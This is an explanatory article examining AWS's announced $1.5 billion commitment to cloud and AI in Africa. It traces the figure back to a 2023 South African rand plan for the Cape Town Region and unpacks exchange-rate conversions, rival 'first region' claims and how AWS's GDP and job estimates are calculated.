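# Amazon Web Services' $1.5 billion commitment to cloud and AI in Africa

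## What AWS is and how it came to build data centres in South Africa

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out computing over the internet. On 10 September 2026, Malinga (2026) reported in *AWS puts $2.3bn behind Africa's cloud, AI future* that AWS had invested over $819 million in African infrastructure since 2018 and had committed a further $1.5 billion until 2029. Jyoti Ball, AWS's general manager for Sub-Saharan Africa, gave the second figure at a company conference in Johannesburg. AWS's *South Africa Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) lists both figures with their rand equivalents, R15.6 billion and R30.4 billion, which AWS had already published in April 2023. According to AWS's *Amazon Web Services investment in South Africa results in economic ripple effect*, it had spent the first amount by the end of 2022 and planned to spend the second by 2029. The 2026 commitment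 therefore looks like the 2023 plan restated in dollars. It remains unclear how much of the money is new, what it buys and who benefits.

### Renting a computer

Cloud computing lets customers rent computing, storage and software over the internet from a provider's data centres instead of buying, housing and maintaining their own servers. The basic AWS product, Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), rents out virtual servers, each of which is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a whole computer for the person using it.

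In 2006, Marc Brooker, later a senior engineer at AWS, was a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town. He had spent six months, and much of the laboratory's remaining funding, building one powerful machine for radar simulations. According to Amazon's *Firing up cloud machines like elves on roller skates*, a visitor from the company's Seattle headquarters told him in a Cape Town bar that anybody with a credit card would be able to rent a server by the minute. Customers could also add and drop machines at will. AWS's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon EC2* reports that one early user, the video company Animoto, went from fewer than 100 virtual servers to 3,400 within a week in 2008.

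AWS makes its money by charging customers for how much they use. It first billed for EC2 by the hour, then introduced billing by the second in 2017. It also sells hundreds of other services, such as databases, file storage and tools for building AI, many of which run on EC2. AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* explains that Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several companies, ultimately runs on EC2 capacity. A customer who pays for an AI answer through Bedrock is therefore also paying for time on a machine in an AWS data centre.

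In 2025 AWS made $45.6 billion in operating income, the profit left after the costs of running the business. That was more than the $34.3 billion Amazon made from its North American and international segments combined. Amazon reported that AWS's operating income rose to $16.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, from $10.2 billion a year earlier.

### Capital spending and running costs

Capital spending buys things that last for years, such as land, buildings, generators and servers. Running costs cover what a business uses up, such as electricity, wages and repairs. Suppose a firm buys a server for R500,000 and expects to use it for five years. It pays the full price at once, but its accounts spread the cost as depreciation, which reduces profit by R100,000 a year for five years. An electricity bill reduces profit in full in the year the firm uses the power.

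Renting from a cloud provider turns capital spending into an operating cost. The customer has no servers to depreciate and pays a bill that rises and falls with use. AWS does the capital spending instead and carries the risk that nobody rents the machines. Amazon's cash figures show the scale of that spending. Its operations brought in $161.4 billion in cash over the twelve months to June 2026, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after purchases of property and equipment, was negative $7.6 billion.

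In its fact sheet, AWS describes the Cape Town figures as money "invested" and does not separate capital spending from running costs. Spending on new halls and servers adds capacity that customers can rent, while spending on electricity and salaries keeps existing capacity working. Even capital spending may only replace worn-out machines. A total that includes running costs is therefore weaker evidence of expansion than an equal total spent only on construction and equipment.

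### Regions, zones and smaller sites

AWS sorts its buildings into a few types, and its claims about Africa depend on these types. The largest is the Region, a group of data centres in one area, such as af-south-1 in Cape Town. Before starting a virtual server, a customer picks a Region, usually to be near users or to comply with a law about where data may be stored. AWS keeps Regions separate and does not automatically copy customers' data between them, according to its *Regions and Zones*. AWS had 39 Regions worldwide in 2026.

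Each Region contains several Availability Zones, and the Cape Town Region has three. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and physical security. The zones in a Region are far enough apart that a fire or flood is unlikely to stop two of them, but close enough that data passes between them with very little delay. If a bank runs its payment system in only one zone, it loses the system when that zone fails. If it runs copies in two zones and has designed the software to switch between them, the second copy takes over. This is particularly important in South Africa, which has had long periods of load shedding, the planned power cuts its electricity utility uses to ration supply. AWS (2020) stated when the Region opened that each Cape Town zone has backup power for such cuts.

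Three smaller kinds of site bring some of this closer to users elsewhere:

- A Local Zone is a small AWS site in another city. It offers some computing and storage near the people who use it and has its own internet connection, but it is an extension of a full Region.
- An Outpost is AWS hardware on a customer's own premises. AWS operates and monitors it as part of a Region, although the machines stand in the customer's building. An agreement of August 2026 between AWS and the authority in charge of Kenya's Konza technology city covers one, as Whitehead (2026), in *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement*, reported.
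- An edge location speeds up delivery. It belongs to a network called CloudFront and keeps copies of web pages, pictures and video, so that a reader in Johannesburg can receive a photograph from Johannesburg instead of from Europe. It does not replace a data centre in which customers run databases and rent servers.

An announcement of new "infrastructure" could refer to an edge location, a Local Zone or a Region, but only a Region gives a customer several independent zones to build on.

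### From an office in Cape Town to a Region

Amazon had engineers in South Africa for more than fifteen years before it had a Region there. It opened a development centre in Cape Town in December 2004, according to *Expanding the AWS Cloud*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels. David Brown, an engineer on the small team that built EC2 and later an AWS vice-president, told Gibson that Chris Pinkham led the team and that its members included engineers and students from four South African universities. The team started in a house in the suburb of Llandudno and then moved to an office in Constantia, which MyBroadband, a South African technology site, describes as full of patio furniture.

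EC2 opened to its first outside users in August 2006, with one type of server in one Region, in northern Virginia. South Africans had written much of the software, but the nearest computers that ran it were overseas and remained so for years. AWS opened a Johannesburg office in 2015 to sell the service and support customers.

The first physical link came on 12 December 2017, when AWS brought its Direct Connect service to two Teraco data centres, one in Cape Town and one in Johannesburg. Direct Connect gives customers a private line into Amazon's network, which is often cheaper and steadier than the public internet. However, the line led abroad. AWS (2017) listed both sites under its Ireland Region, from which customers could reach its other Regions.

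AWS then opened edge locations in Johannesburg and Cape Town in 2018. The Johannesburg location was the first in Africa, and AWS expected it to cut delays for South African viewers by up to 75%, according to its *Amazon CloudFront Announces New Edge Locations in Johannesburg and Bangalore*. The Cape Town location followed on 12 July. AWS's own dates differ slightly, as its *Amazon CloudFront announces four new Edge locations* (2018) puts the Johannesburg launch in June, while a press release that October put both launches in May.

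In that press release, dated 25 October 2018, AWS announced the Region and promised three Availability Zones in Cape Town in the first half of 2020 (AWS, 2018). It also quoted customers on what they lacked. The bank Absa, which had used AWS as its main cloud provider for three years, wanted shorter delays. MiX Telematics, a vehicle-tracking company, had closed its own data centres and was running on AWS in Ireland, Australia and the United States. Others wanted to keep data inside the country, partly because of the Protection of Personal Information Act, a privacy law then coming into force. The R15.6 billion in the fact sheet covers only money invested since that announcement, so it leaves out the development centre's first fourteen years.

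AWS opened the Region, its 23rd, on schedule on 22 April 2020, with three zones and a limited range of servers and services. *Now Open*, AWS's launch-day post, lists eight families of virtual server, all with ordinary processors and no AI chips. It also lists more than 40 of the over 175 services AWS offered worldwide, none of them for machine learning. The money spent by then had paid for a place to run websites, databases and banking systems, and AI came later.

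### Who was first

In its 2026 fact sheet, AWS calls itself the "first major cloud provider" to have opened a "full infrastructure region" in Africa, based on the Cape Town launch. Two competitors have made similar claims with earlier dates.

Huawei (2018) unveiled a South African region on 14 November 2018 and called itself the world's first cloud provider to operate a local data centre serving Africa, although services were not due to start until the end of the year. ITWeb Africa reported in February 2019 that the company was still preparing to open its "first availability zone" that March and was leasing the Johannesburg data centre from a partner. In 2025 the head of Huawei's South African cloud business still dated the launch to 2018, and said the company had been the first of the very large cloud providers to launch a data centre in the country, according to ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud showcases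 cloud, AI technology leadership*.

Microsoft opened two regions in March 2019, one in Johannesburg and one in Cape Town. *Microsoft’s Azure Cloud Data Centers Expands to South Africa* (Vanian, 2019) covered the opening on 6 March. Microsoft described itself as "the first global provider to deliver cloud services from datacenters on the continent". Customers could rent servers in these data centres, which opened more than a year before AWS's. At first they offered only Azure, Microsoft's counterpart to AWS. Microsoft expected to add its office software by the third quarter of 2019 and its business applications in the fourth.

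When AWS opened its region with three Availability Zones, Microsoft's two regions had none. Johannesburg received its three a year and a half later, in October 2021, according to Microsoft's *South Africa North Availability Zones now generally available* (2021). Providers differ in what they call a region. Many launch with three zones, but some start with one and add more, as DCD's *Microsoft adds Availability Zones to South Africa and South Korea Azure regions* points out.

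AWS's claim depends on the word "full", which its fact sheet does not define. The word most naturally means a Region by AWS's own standard, with at least three separate zones. By that definition, AWS was ahead of Microsoft. If a region is any place on the continent where a large provider rents out computing from its own data centres, Microsoft was first by thirteen months. The case for Huawei depends on counting either its announcement or a leased building, and AWS may have included the word "major" to exclude Huawei.

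The technical difference mattered to some customers. A Microsoft customer could keep a backup in the other region, but the two were more than 1,000 kilometres apart. Over that distance copies usually lag behind the original, so a sudden failure can lose the latest transactions. Zones in one metropolitan area are close enough for copies to stay synchronised, which matters a great deal to a bank but very little to a company with a simple marketing website. Microsoft also took Cape Town off its public list of regions at the start of 2021, and DCD thought the region might have become available only on request. For much of that year, Microsoft publicly listed only one South African region, which still had no zones. When the zones arrived, Microsoft's *Azure Availability Zones to enable competitiveness of SA businesses* (2021) presented them as important for keeping a business running through a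 disaster.

AWS made narrower claims at the time than those in the fact sheet. In 2018 Vogels called Cape Town "our first Region in Africa", and in the opening-day post AWS also counted only its own Regions. In April 2020, however, the South African news site TechCentral introduced the Cape Town data centres as the first on the continent, then noted one paragraph later that Microsoft had opened two in South Africa the year before.

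## What AWS said in 2026 and where the figures come from

### A speech in August, a headline in September

Jyoti Ball mentioned the $1.5 billion at the AWS Summit Johannesburg, the company's yearly South African conference, in the third week of August 2026. The first report, *AI and cloud set to transform Africa* (Gibson, 2026), appeared on the news site IT-Online on 19 August. Gibson wrote that AWS had invested $890 million since 2018 and had committed $1.5 billion "going forward". Most of the article is about Ball's argument that Africa can use AI to skip stages of development, and two sentences are about the money.

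Three weeks later, on 10 September, Malinga wrote about the speech again on ITWeb and quoted Ball as saying, "We've committed a further $1.5 billion until 2029". Malinga attributed the other figure, more than $819 million since 2018, to the company, not to Ball. ITWeb added the two for its headline, which gives about $2.3 billion. On 12 September the news site iAfrica published Whitehead's *AWS Commits $1.5bn to Africa Through 2029 and Makes the Leapfrog Case* (2026), which left out the earlier spending.

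Both headlines are in the present tense, so a reader would assume that AWS had just made a decision. Ball had said only that AWS had committed the money, which would also be true if it had made the decision years earlier. AWS had already spent more than a third of the $2.3 billion. ITWeb's summary of its article also attributed the $819 million to "skills development and infrastructure", although AWS's fact sheet assigns all of it to the Cape Town Region.

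Gibson's $890 million is probably a mishearing. ITWeb's $819 million matches the fact sheet, and "eight hundred and nineteen" is easily mistaken for "eight hundred and ninety" in a conference hall. It is less likely that someone at AWS converted the same rand amount at a newer exchange rate. At 17.5 rand to the dollar, R15.6 billion comes to about $890 million, but R30.4 billion comes to $1.7 billion, and Gibson heard $1.5 billion.

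### The plan of April 2023

AWS published the rand figures on 13 April 2023 in an economic impact study, which gives the company's own estimate of what its spending adds to South African output and jobs. The study came out during the South African Investment Conference, where companies make investment pledges to the government, according to Business Day's *No heads in the AWS cloud* (2023). It used Amazon's financial projections.

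The accompanying press release, available on ITWeb as *AWS plans to invest up to R30.4bn into its cloud infrastructure*, gives an estimated total of R46 billion, made up of R15.6 billion spent from 2018 through 2022 and R30.4 billion planned by 2029.

In the press release, AWS defined investment broadly, counting "all cash expenses directly attributable" to the Cape Town Region. These include imported equipment and software, construction labour and materials, wages, contractors' fees, utility bills and building upkeep. The total therefore combines capital spending and running costs, and AWS did not give the split in the release.

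AWS's R15.6 billion for the five years from 2018 to 2022 averages R3.1 billion a year, and its R30.4 billion for the seven years from 2023 to 2029 averages R4.3 billion, which is 39% more. AWS could meet the higher average without building any faster than before. It announced the Region only in October 2018, and if its spending began then, the earlier average rises to about R3.7 billion and the increase shrinks to 17%. The Region opened in April 2020, so AWS had fewer than three years of full running costs in the first period and will have seven in the second. Wages and electricity prices also tend to rise with inflation.

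Some of the first coverage got the new amount wrong. On the day of the announcement, TechCentral reported that Amazon would invest "up to another R14.8-billion" by 2029, rounded to R15 billion in the headline. That figure is R30.4 billion minus the R15.6 billion already spent, so TechCentral seems to have read R30.4 billion as a total that included past spending. The press release left room for this mistake because its headline said "up to R30.4bn" by 2029 without giving a start date.

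The new money cannot have been R14.8 billion, because the total would then be R30.4 billion. In the same release, AWS gave the total as R46 billion, which is R15.6 billion plus R30.4 billion, and TechCentral repeated that total a few paragraphs down. AWS was clearer on its blog, where it wrote that it planned to invest R30.4 billion "more". Amrote Abdella, who held Ball's job at the time, explained it the same way to Business Day.

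Four months later, when AWS opened a training centre in Cape Town in August 2023, the provincial government presented the older sum as news. The Western Cape Government (2023) titled its statement *WCG welcomes Amazon Web Services R15.6 bn investment and Skills Centre opening*, but the text correctly says that AWS had spent this amount between 2018 and 2022.

### How a South African plan became African money

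AWS repeated the figures at its Johannesburg summit on 29 August 2024. Chris Erasmus, then its country manager for South Africa, said that AWS had invested R15.6 billion since announcing the Region in 2018. He also gave the R46 billion total and described it as spending on the South African business, Malinga (2024) reported in *AWS reaffirms commitment to SA’s infrastructure, job creation*. Malinga noted that AWS had announced the R30.4 billion the year before.

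Other reporters at the same summit wrote about investment in Africa as a whole. CIO Africa's *AWS Investment In Africa To Reach $1.7B By 2029* described the R30.4 billion as an additional sum for infrastructure and cloud services "on the African continent". Gibson, who also covered the 2024 event, wrote that AWS had already invested R15.6 billion in infrastructure in Africa. In Kenya, TechTrendsKE's *AWS reaffirms its commitment to cloud and AI development in Africa* (2024) reported a further $1.7 billion and left out the rand amount, as did ITWeb Africa. Without the rand figure, readers could not easily recognise the plan from the year before.

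AWS's own wording probably encouraged the change. The Region's official name is "AWS Africa (Cape Town)", and Erasmus spoke of investing "in the continent" in the same speech where he gave the South African figures. The wider description is also partly true, because customers elsewhere in Africa can rent servers in Cape Town and so benefit from the spending, even if none of it takes place in their country.

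The 2023 definition gives little reason to expect that any of the $1.5 billion will be spent in Kenya or Nigeria. CIO Africa listed AWS's Johannesburg office, a development centre in Kenya and Local Zones in Nigeria as examples of what the investment included. AWS opened the Johannesburg office in 2015, three years before the count begins. The Kenyan centre employs software developers, and its costs would not normally be attributable to data centres in Cape Town. A Local Zone depends on a full Region, so AWS might count part of its cost, but the press release does not make this clear.

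The connection with AI also came later. The 2023 press release mentions AI only in the standard paragraph describing the company. By August 2024 the coverage was about "cloud and AI", because Erasmus and his colleagues had shown off Amazon Bedrock at the summit. In 2026 ITWeb linked the $2.3 billion to "Africa's cloud, AI future". The R30.4 billion did not change in those three years. AWS may well spend part of it on AI, since it can decide each year which machines to buy, but it has never said how much.

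### Why R30.4 billion has been worth $1.5 billion, $1.6 billion, $1.7 billion and $1.8 billion

AWS published its plan in rand, so the plan's value in dollars depends on the exchange rate. When the rand weakens, the same amount of rand converts to fewer dollars.

Within days of the announcement, reporters had converted the R30.4 billion into different dollar amounts. Sehloho (2023), in *Amazon Web Services to invest $1.8B in South Africa*, used a rate of about 16.9 rand to the dollar. The same article gives the R46 billion total as $2.5 billion, which implies a rate of 18.4. At that rate, the R30.4 billion would have been $1.65 billion, so the $1.8 billion figure seems to come from an out-of-date rate. CIO Africa's *AWS To Invest $1.6B Into Its Cloud Infrastructure In South Africa* and African Review's *AWS to invest in South African cloud infrastructure* both give $1.6 billion, while NextBillion's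 *Amazon to invest USD 1.7 Billion in South Africa* gives $1.7 billion.

The difference between $1.6 billion and $1.7 billion is mostly rounding. R30.4 billion is worth $1.65 billion at 18.42 rand to the dollar. The rate averaged 18.45 in 2023 and 18.34 in 2024, according to the OECD's *Currency Conversions*, republished in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. R30.4 billion therefore rounds to $1.6 billion at the 2023 average and $1.7 billion at the 2024 average, although the two rates differ by only about ten cents.

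AWS's own figure of $1.5 billion is harder to explain. It implies a rate of 20.3 rand to the dollar, while the $819 million beside it in the AWS fact sheet implies 19.0. At 19.0, the R30.4 billion would have been $1.596 billion, which rounds to $1.6 billion. AWS may have rounded down, or converted the two sums on different days. Neither rate matches the average for any year from 2018 to 2024, and the rand was considerably stronger in 2026. *South Africa lands $52 billion in pledges to power new investment drive* (Adejumobi, 2026) converted R889.8 billion at about 17.1 that spring. At that rate, the R30.4 billion would be $1.8 billion again.

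The table shows how the wording and the dollar amount changed while the rand amount stayed the same.

| Date | Source | Wording | Rand | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AWS press release on ITWeb | "plans to invest" in South Africa by 2029 | R30.4bn | not given |
| April 2023 | Sehloho | plans to invest in South Africa by 2029 | R30.4bn | $1.8bn |
| April 2023 | CIO Africa | plan to invest in South Africa by 2029 | R30.4bn | $1.6bn |
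| August 2024 | CIO Africa | committed to investing on the African continent by 2029 | R30.4bn | $1.7bn |
| 2026 | AWS fact sheet | further "committed investment" in the Cape Town Region by the end of 2029 | R30.4bn | $1.5bn |
| August 2026 | Ball, quoted by Malinga | "committed a further" sum until 2029 | not given | $1.5bn |

Someone who followed only the dollars would conclude that AWS had cut its plan by $300 million between 2023 and 2026. It had not.

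The $819 million figure, by contrast, understates AWS's past spending. AWS spent that money between 2018 and 2022, when a dollar cost far fewer rand than at the fact sheet's exchange rate. According to the OECD, the average rate was 13.25 rand to the dollar in 2018, 14.45 in 2019, 16.46 in 2020, 14.78 in 2021 and 16.37 in 2022. AWS has not published the amount for each year, but if it spent an equal R3.12 billion every year, the total at each year's rate would be about $1.04 billion. Even if AWS had spent everything in 2020, when the rand was at its weakest, the total would have been about $950 million.

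The planned increase in annual spending is smaller in dollars than in rand, where it is 39%. AWS spent roughly $208 million a year in the first period. The plan comes to $214 million a year at the exchange rate behind AWS's $1.5 billion figure, an increase of about 3%, or $254 million a year at the spring 2026 exchange rate, an increase of about 22%.

The exchange rate matters because much of the money goes on imported equipment, which suppliers usually price in dollars. A server that costs $10,000 costs R203,000 at 20.3 rand to the dollar and R171,000 at 17.1. If AWS treats the R30.4 billion as a fixed budget in rand, a stronger rand buys more servers. If it budgets in dollars, as an American company might, it needs fewer rand to meet the same target. AWS has not said which it does, although it published the original plan only in rand.

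### Whether any of the money is new

The rand amounts alone strongly suggest that Ball was restating the 2023 plan. A new commitment would be very unlikely to also equal R30.4 billion, end in 2029 and follow a first instalment of R15.6 billion.

The 2026 fact sheet gives "over" R15.6 billion as the amount invested "since" 2018 and R30.4 billion as still to come, but AWS probably never updated the first figure. If the R15.6 billion ran up to 2026, AWS would have spent almost nothing on Cape Town after 2022, while it was running three Availability Zones and adding services to them. It would then have to spend R30.4 billion between September 2026 and the end of 2029, about R9.1 billion a year and nearly three times its earlier pace. Because the fact sheet uses the word "over", its figure remains true however much more AWS has spent.

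AWS could still have announced a separate sum elsewhere, but there is no sign that it did. At the August 2025 Johannesburg summit, AWS executives said the company would increase its investment in South Africa, but *AWS stacks AI capabilities to drive further investment in SA* (Tredger, 2025) reported no amount. In May 2026, *Building South Africa's Digital Future*, by AWS's new country manager (Hickman, 2026), repeated a growth estimate from the 2023 study but named no new investment.

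The government's investment conference in March 2026 would have been an obvious place for AWS to announce a new R30.4 billion commitment. *Pledges announced at 2026 investment conference* (Inside Metros, 2026) lists company pledges starting with R60 billion from the petrochemical company Sasol, followed by R25 billion from Cornubia 957. A R30.4 billion pledge from AWS would have come second, but AWS is not on the list. The same report gives a total of R23.6 billion for a group of 11 pledges in technology and financial services, so that group could not have included an AWS pledge of that size either. A company can invest without making a pledge at a conference, so the list is only supporting evidence.

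AWS announced other sums in 2026 that are easy to confuse with this one. At the summit where Ball spoke, another executive, Jonathan Allen, promoted a new unit that will send engineers to work inside customers' businesses and build AI systems with them. *$1bn AWS engineering firm to accelerate African AI* (Malinga, 2026) reports that AWS is putting $1 billion into the unit, but AWS had announced that sum in June for customers worldwide, with no stated share for Africa. *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a $100 million health programme, announced in November, that includes Kenyan participants. The programme consists of credits, which recipients use to pay for AWS services. These credits cost AWS only what it spends to provide the services, and they do not pay for new infrastructure.

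In 2019 AWS started a programme to invest more than $20 million, or R365 million, in small black-owned South African technology businesses by December 2026, according to its blog. It also gave South African start-ups access to more than R340 million in credits between 2018 and 2022. The credits are not cash expenses, so they should not be part of the R15.6 billion. The small-business programme may or may not be included, but R365 million would make little difference to a R46 billion total.

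### What AWS has not disclosed

The biggest gap is how much of the R30.4 billion AWS has already spent. Its published total of R15.6 billion runs to the end of 2022. Erasmus gave that figure in August 2024, and the fact sheet has the same one in 2026. No public figure covers 2023 to 2026.

By the end of August 2026, 44 of the plan's 84 months had passed. If AWS had spent at an even pace, it would have used about R16 billion of the R30.4 billion, bringing its total since 2018 to more than R31 billion. About R14.5 billion would remain, or roughly $850 million at that spring's exchange rate. AWS would therefore have already spent a little over half of the "further $1.5 billion" when Ball mentioned it. The true share could be higher or lower, because a company may spend heavily on a data centre building in one year and then fill it with servers over several more.

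The total may also be out of date. AWS made its forecast in early 2023, and Amazon's spending on data centres has since grown greatly because of AI. Executives promised an increase for South Africa in 2025, which could mean a total above R46 billion or only the rise already planned.

It is also unclear how firmly the plan binds AWS. The press release is worded cautiously, saying that AWS "plans" to invest and "estimates" the total, and its headline includes "up to". But in an interview that same week, Abdella called the R46 billion "our commitment", and by 2026 AWS's fact sheet used the word "committed". This change in wording does not necessarily mean that AWS's obligations changed. Hickman wrote in 2026 that AWS had "committed to adding an estimated R80 billion" to South Africa's output, although an estimate cannot be binding. AWS has not mentioned a contract with the South African government,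 a minimum for any year or a penalty for spending less.

*Foreign direct investment projects*, an independent list kept by the South African research institute TIPS, includes R30 billion from AWS for the third quarter of 2023. TIPS classified the project as an expansion that AWS had only announced, whereas it listed AWS's R4.5 billion headquarters complex in Cape Town, which a property trust was building, as under construction. TIPS gave the location of the R30 billion project as "multiple locations" and the period as ten years, neither of which matches AWS's press release.

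Announced investments in South Africa often fail to materialise. Companies and institutions had pledged about R1.5 trillion at the government's conferences since 2018, but only R634 billion of it, just under 42%, had reached the economy by March 2026, according to TimesLIVE's *South Africa wins record investment pledges, but delivery gap persists* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey puts the usual share for foreign investment worldwide at 60% to 80%. The South African share could still rise because some of the pledges are recent.

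AWS's pledge is more likely to be met than the average one. The company opened the Region on schedule, and by its own account had spent R15.6 billion before it announced the rest. It can also hardly avoid much of the remaining spending, because it has to pay for electricity, staff and replacement servers for as long as it keeps its customers in Cape Town. AWS will therefore probably spend a large part of the R30.4 billion whether or not anyone holds it to the plan. Spending to add capacity is uncertain, because AWS can speed it up, delay it or cancel it as demand changes.

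## How AWS turns its spending into estimates of growth and jobs

In the economic impact study it published with the 2023 plan, AWS also estimated that its Cape Town Region added R12 billion to South Africa's gross domestic product (GDP) from 2018 through 2022 and would add another R68 billion by 2029, for a total of R80 billion. GDP is the value that a country's producers add to the goods and services they buy in. AWS estimated that its spending also supports an average of more than 5,700 full-time equivalent (FTE) jobs a year at local suppliers. One FTE is the work one full-time employee does in a year, so twelve builders who each work for a month make one FTE.

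AWS released the study as a PDF, which the South African technology site Hypertext embedded in its coverage. The press release gives the results but little detail on how AWS calculated them. AWS explained the method more fully in similar studies of its Regions in Spain (AWS, 2021), France (AWS, 2022) and Israel (AWS, 2023). The South African press release shares whole phrases with the French study, so AWS probably used the same method for both.

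### Imports count as investment but not as local output

AWS counts all the cash it spends on the Region as investment, even though much of it immediately leaves the country. If AWS buys a R1 million server from a foreign manufacturer, its investment total rises by R1 million, but South African producers make nothing extra. If it pays a Cape Town firm R1 million to lay cables, most of the money becomes income for people and businesses in South Africa. Amazon makes this distinction in its published method for estimating the effects of its solar and wind farms, which assigns no local economic impact to imported goods and services.

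The press release does not split the R46 billion between imports and local purchases, and the French and Israeli studies do not split their totals either. This makes AWS's calculations hard to check.

### Input-output analysis

AWS used input-output analysis, a standard method for this kind of estimate that won the economist Wassily Leontief a Nobel Prize in 1973. Microsoft's *Understanding economic impact in local communities* describes the same approach for the company's data centres in Malaysia. The method starts with a table of what each industry in a country buys from the others. AWS took its South African data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also publishes statistics on non-members, and combined them with Amazon's own financial projections.

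The table makes it possible to follow a payment from one business to the next. A builder who wins a contract from AWS buys cement and electricity, the cement maker buys electricity too, and the power company hires builders for repairs. One formula adds up all these rounds of buying:

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

- f is the list of AWS's purchases from each local industry.
- A is the table of what industries buy from each other. Each column belongs to one industry and gives its purchases from every local industry for each rand of its own output.
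- I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which plays the part of the number 1.
- The exponent −1 stands for the inverse, the equivalent of dividing by (I − A).
- x is the answer, a list of the total output that each industry has to produce.

The table shows where each rand of an industry's output goes in an invented economy with two industries, construction and electricity. Its first two rows make up A.

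| For each rand of output | Construction | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases from local construction | R0.10 | R0.10 |
| Purchases from local electricity | R0.20 | R0.20 |
| Imports | R0.10 | R0.20 |
| Value added (pay, profit and taxes) | R0.60 | R0.50 |

Suppose AWS spends R100 million, of which R30 million buys imported servers and R70 million pays for local construction. The imported servers are excluded, so f is R70 million for construction and zero for electricity. The builders buy R7 million of services from other builders and R14 million of electricity. Supplying those takes another R2.1 million of construction and R4.2 million of electricity, and each later round is 30% as large as the one before. Including the initial R70 million, the total is R80 million of construction and R20 million of electricity, which matches the formula's result.

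Output overstates GDP because it counts the same electricity twice, once when the power company sells it and again in the price of the building. The last row of the table corrects for this by counting only value added, which is 60% of R80 million plus 50% of R20 million, or R58 million. Suppliers spent the other R12 million of AWS's R70 million on imports. AWS's R100 million has therefore produced R58 million of GDP, a ratio of 0.58.

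If the servers had cost R65 million and the building work R35 million, every local figure would halve. AWS would still report R100 million of investment, but GDP would rise by only R29 million.

Jobs are calculated from output in the same way. If construction needs one FTE for every R1 million of output and electricity one for every R4 million, the first version of the project supports 80 FTEs in construction and five in electricity.

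So far the example covers direct effects, at the firms AWS pays, and indirect effects, at those firms' suppliers. AWS also includes induced effects, which come from workers at all these firms spending their wages in shops and restaurants. If each rand of GDP leads to another 30 cents of GDP through household spending, the R58 million grows to about R83 million. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) uses the term Type I for multipliers that stop at the supply chain and Type II for those that add household spending.

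Without household spending, the ratio cannot exceed one, because each rand AWS spends ends up either as income in South Africa or as payment for an import, and only the income counts towards GDP.

### Why the ratio rises from 0.77 to 2.24

AWS estimates that its R15.6 billion of spending in the first period added R12 billion to GDP, or R0.77 per rand spent. For the second period, it estimates R68 billion of GDP from R30.4 billion of spending, or R2.24 per rand. AWS thus expects each rand spent after 2022 to add nearly three times as much to GDP as each rand spent before. The figure for the whole plan is R1.74 per rand.

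Purchases from suppliers are very unlikely to explain a ratio of 2.24. Even if AWS and its suppliers imported nothing, each rand of GDP would have to produce another 55 cents through household spending to reach that ratio. AWS does import, and its press release lists specialised equipment and software first among its costs.

The main reason is probably that AWS includes its own business in the total. The R12 billion covers value added to South Africa's information technology sector as well as spending on local goods and services, according to Business Day. In the French study, AWS describes the value added to that sector as added "by the sale of AWS". When a Cape Town insurer pays AWS for servers, the payment counts towards GDP, minus what AWS spends on electricity and other supplies. In the Spanish study, AWS counted only what it spent in the country, not the value added of its cloud services.

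Amazon estimated that its $108 billion of spending in the United States since 2011 contributed nearly $38 billion to GDP. Data Center Frontier's *AWS Says U.S. Cloud Computing Infrastructure Investment Exceeds $108 Billion* explains that this figure covers only the effect of money spent locally. The ratio of GDP contribution to spending differs clearly between the two approaches.

| Country | Period | Spending | GDP | Ratio | Counts AWS's own sales |
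|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | from 2011 | $108bn | $38bn | 0.35 | No |
| Spain | ten years from 2021 | €2.5bn | €1.8bn | 0.72 | No |
| South Africa | 2018–2029 | R46bn | R80bn | 1.74 | Yes |
| Israel | 2023–2037 | ILS 26.6bn | ILS 51.7bn | 1.94 | Yes |
| France | 2017–2031 | €6bn | €16.8bn | 2.80 | Yes |

Other estimates fall within the same range. Public First's *Driving Digital Acceleration* gives AWS's figures for Britain as £14 billion of GDP from £8 billion of spending. AWS's figures for Singapore, published by the country's economic development agency, EDB, work out to about one dollar of GDP for each dollar spent. According to Amazon, the consultancy Keystone put the ratio at 0.65 for all of Amazon's businesses in Sweden.

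Timing explains why the South African ratio changes between the two periods. AWS spends most on a data centre while building and equipping it, and earns its money from it afterwards. For a solar or wind farm, Amazon calculates the direct contribution to GDP by subtracting running costs from revenue, then adding back employees' pay because wages are part of value added. It does not subtract construction costs. If AWS treats its data centres similarly, the ratio is bound to rise as a Region ages.

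Suppose a provider spends R10 billion over two years on halls and imported servers. From the third year, it sells R3 billion of computing a year and has annual running costs of R1 billion, including R200 million in pay. Under Amazon's formula, it then adds R2.2 billion a year to GDP. Over the first four years, it spends R12 billion and adds R4.4 billion, a ratio of GDP added to spending of 0.37. Over the next six years, it spends R6 billion and adds R13.2 billion, a ratio of 2.2, even though the business hasn't changed. Replacing worn-out servers would lower the second ratio, and growing sales would raise it.

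The first period includes less than three years of sales from Cape Town, and the second includes seven. AWS's estimates work out at R2.4 billion of GDP a year in the first period and R9.7 billion in the second, which is four times as much from yearly spending only 39% higher.

If AWS's spending in South Africa had the same effect per unit as in Spain, it would account for about R33 billion of the R80 billion, and AWS's own sales for the other R47 billion. With the same effect as in the United States, the spending would account for only R16 billion. In both cases, AWS's own sales would make up more than half of the R80 billion, though the comparisons are rough because countries differ in how much of a data centre they can supply themselves.

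Counting that business is legitimate, since a data centre in Cape Town is part of the South African economy. But AWS presented the results as a "ripple effect", which suggests gains for other people. The R68 billion also depends heavily on a forecast of how much computing customers will buy, so AWS could spend all it planned and still fall short of that figure.

### What the 5,700 jobs are

AWS gives 5,700 jobs as the yearly average for 2018 to 2029 in the press release on ITWeb, but for 2018 to 2022 in its own summary of the study. If both are right, the average after 2022 must also be about 5,700, even though AWS planned to spend considerably more per year in that period. That could happen if the early years involved more building work, which needs many people. Alternatively, one of the two texts may have the wrong dates.

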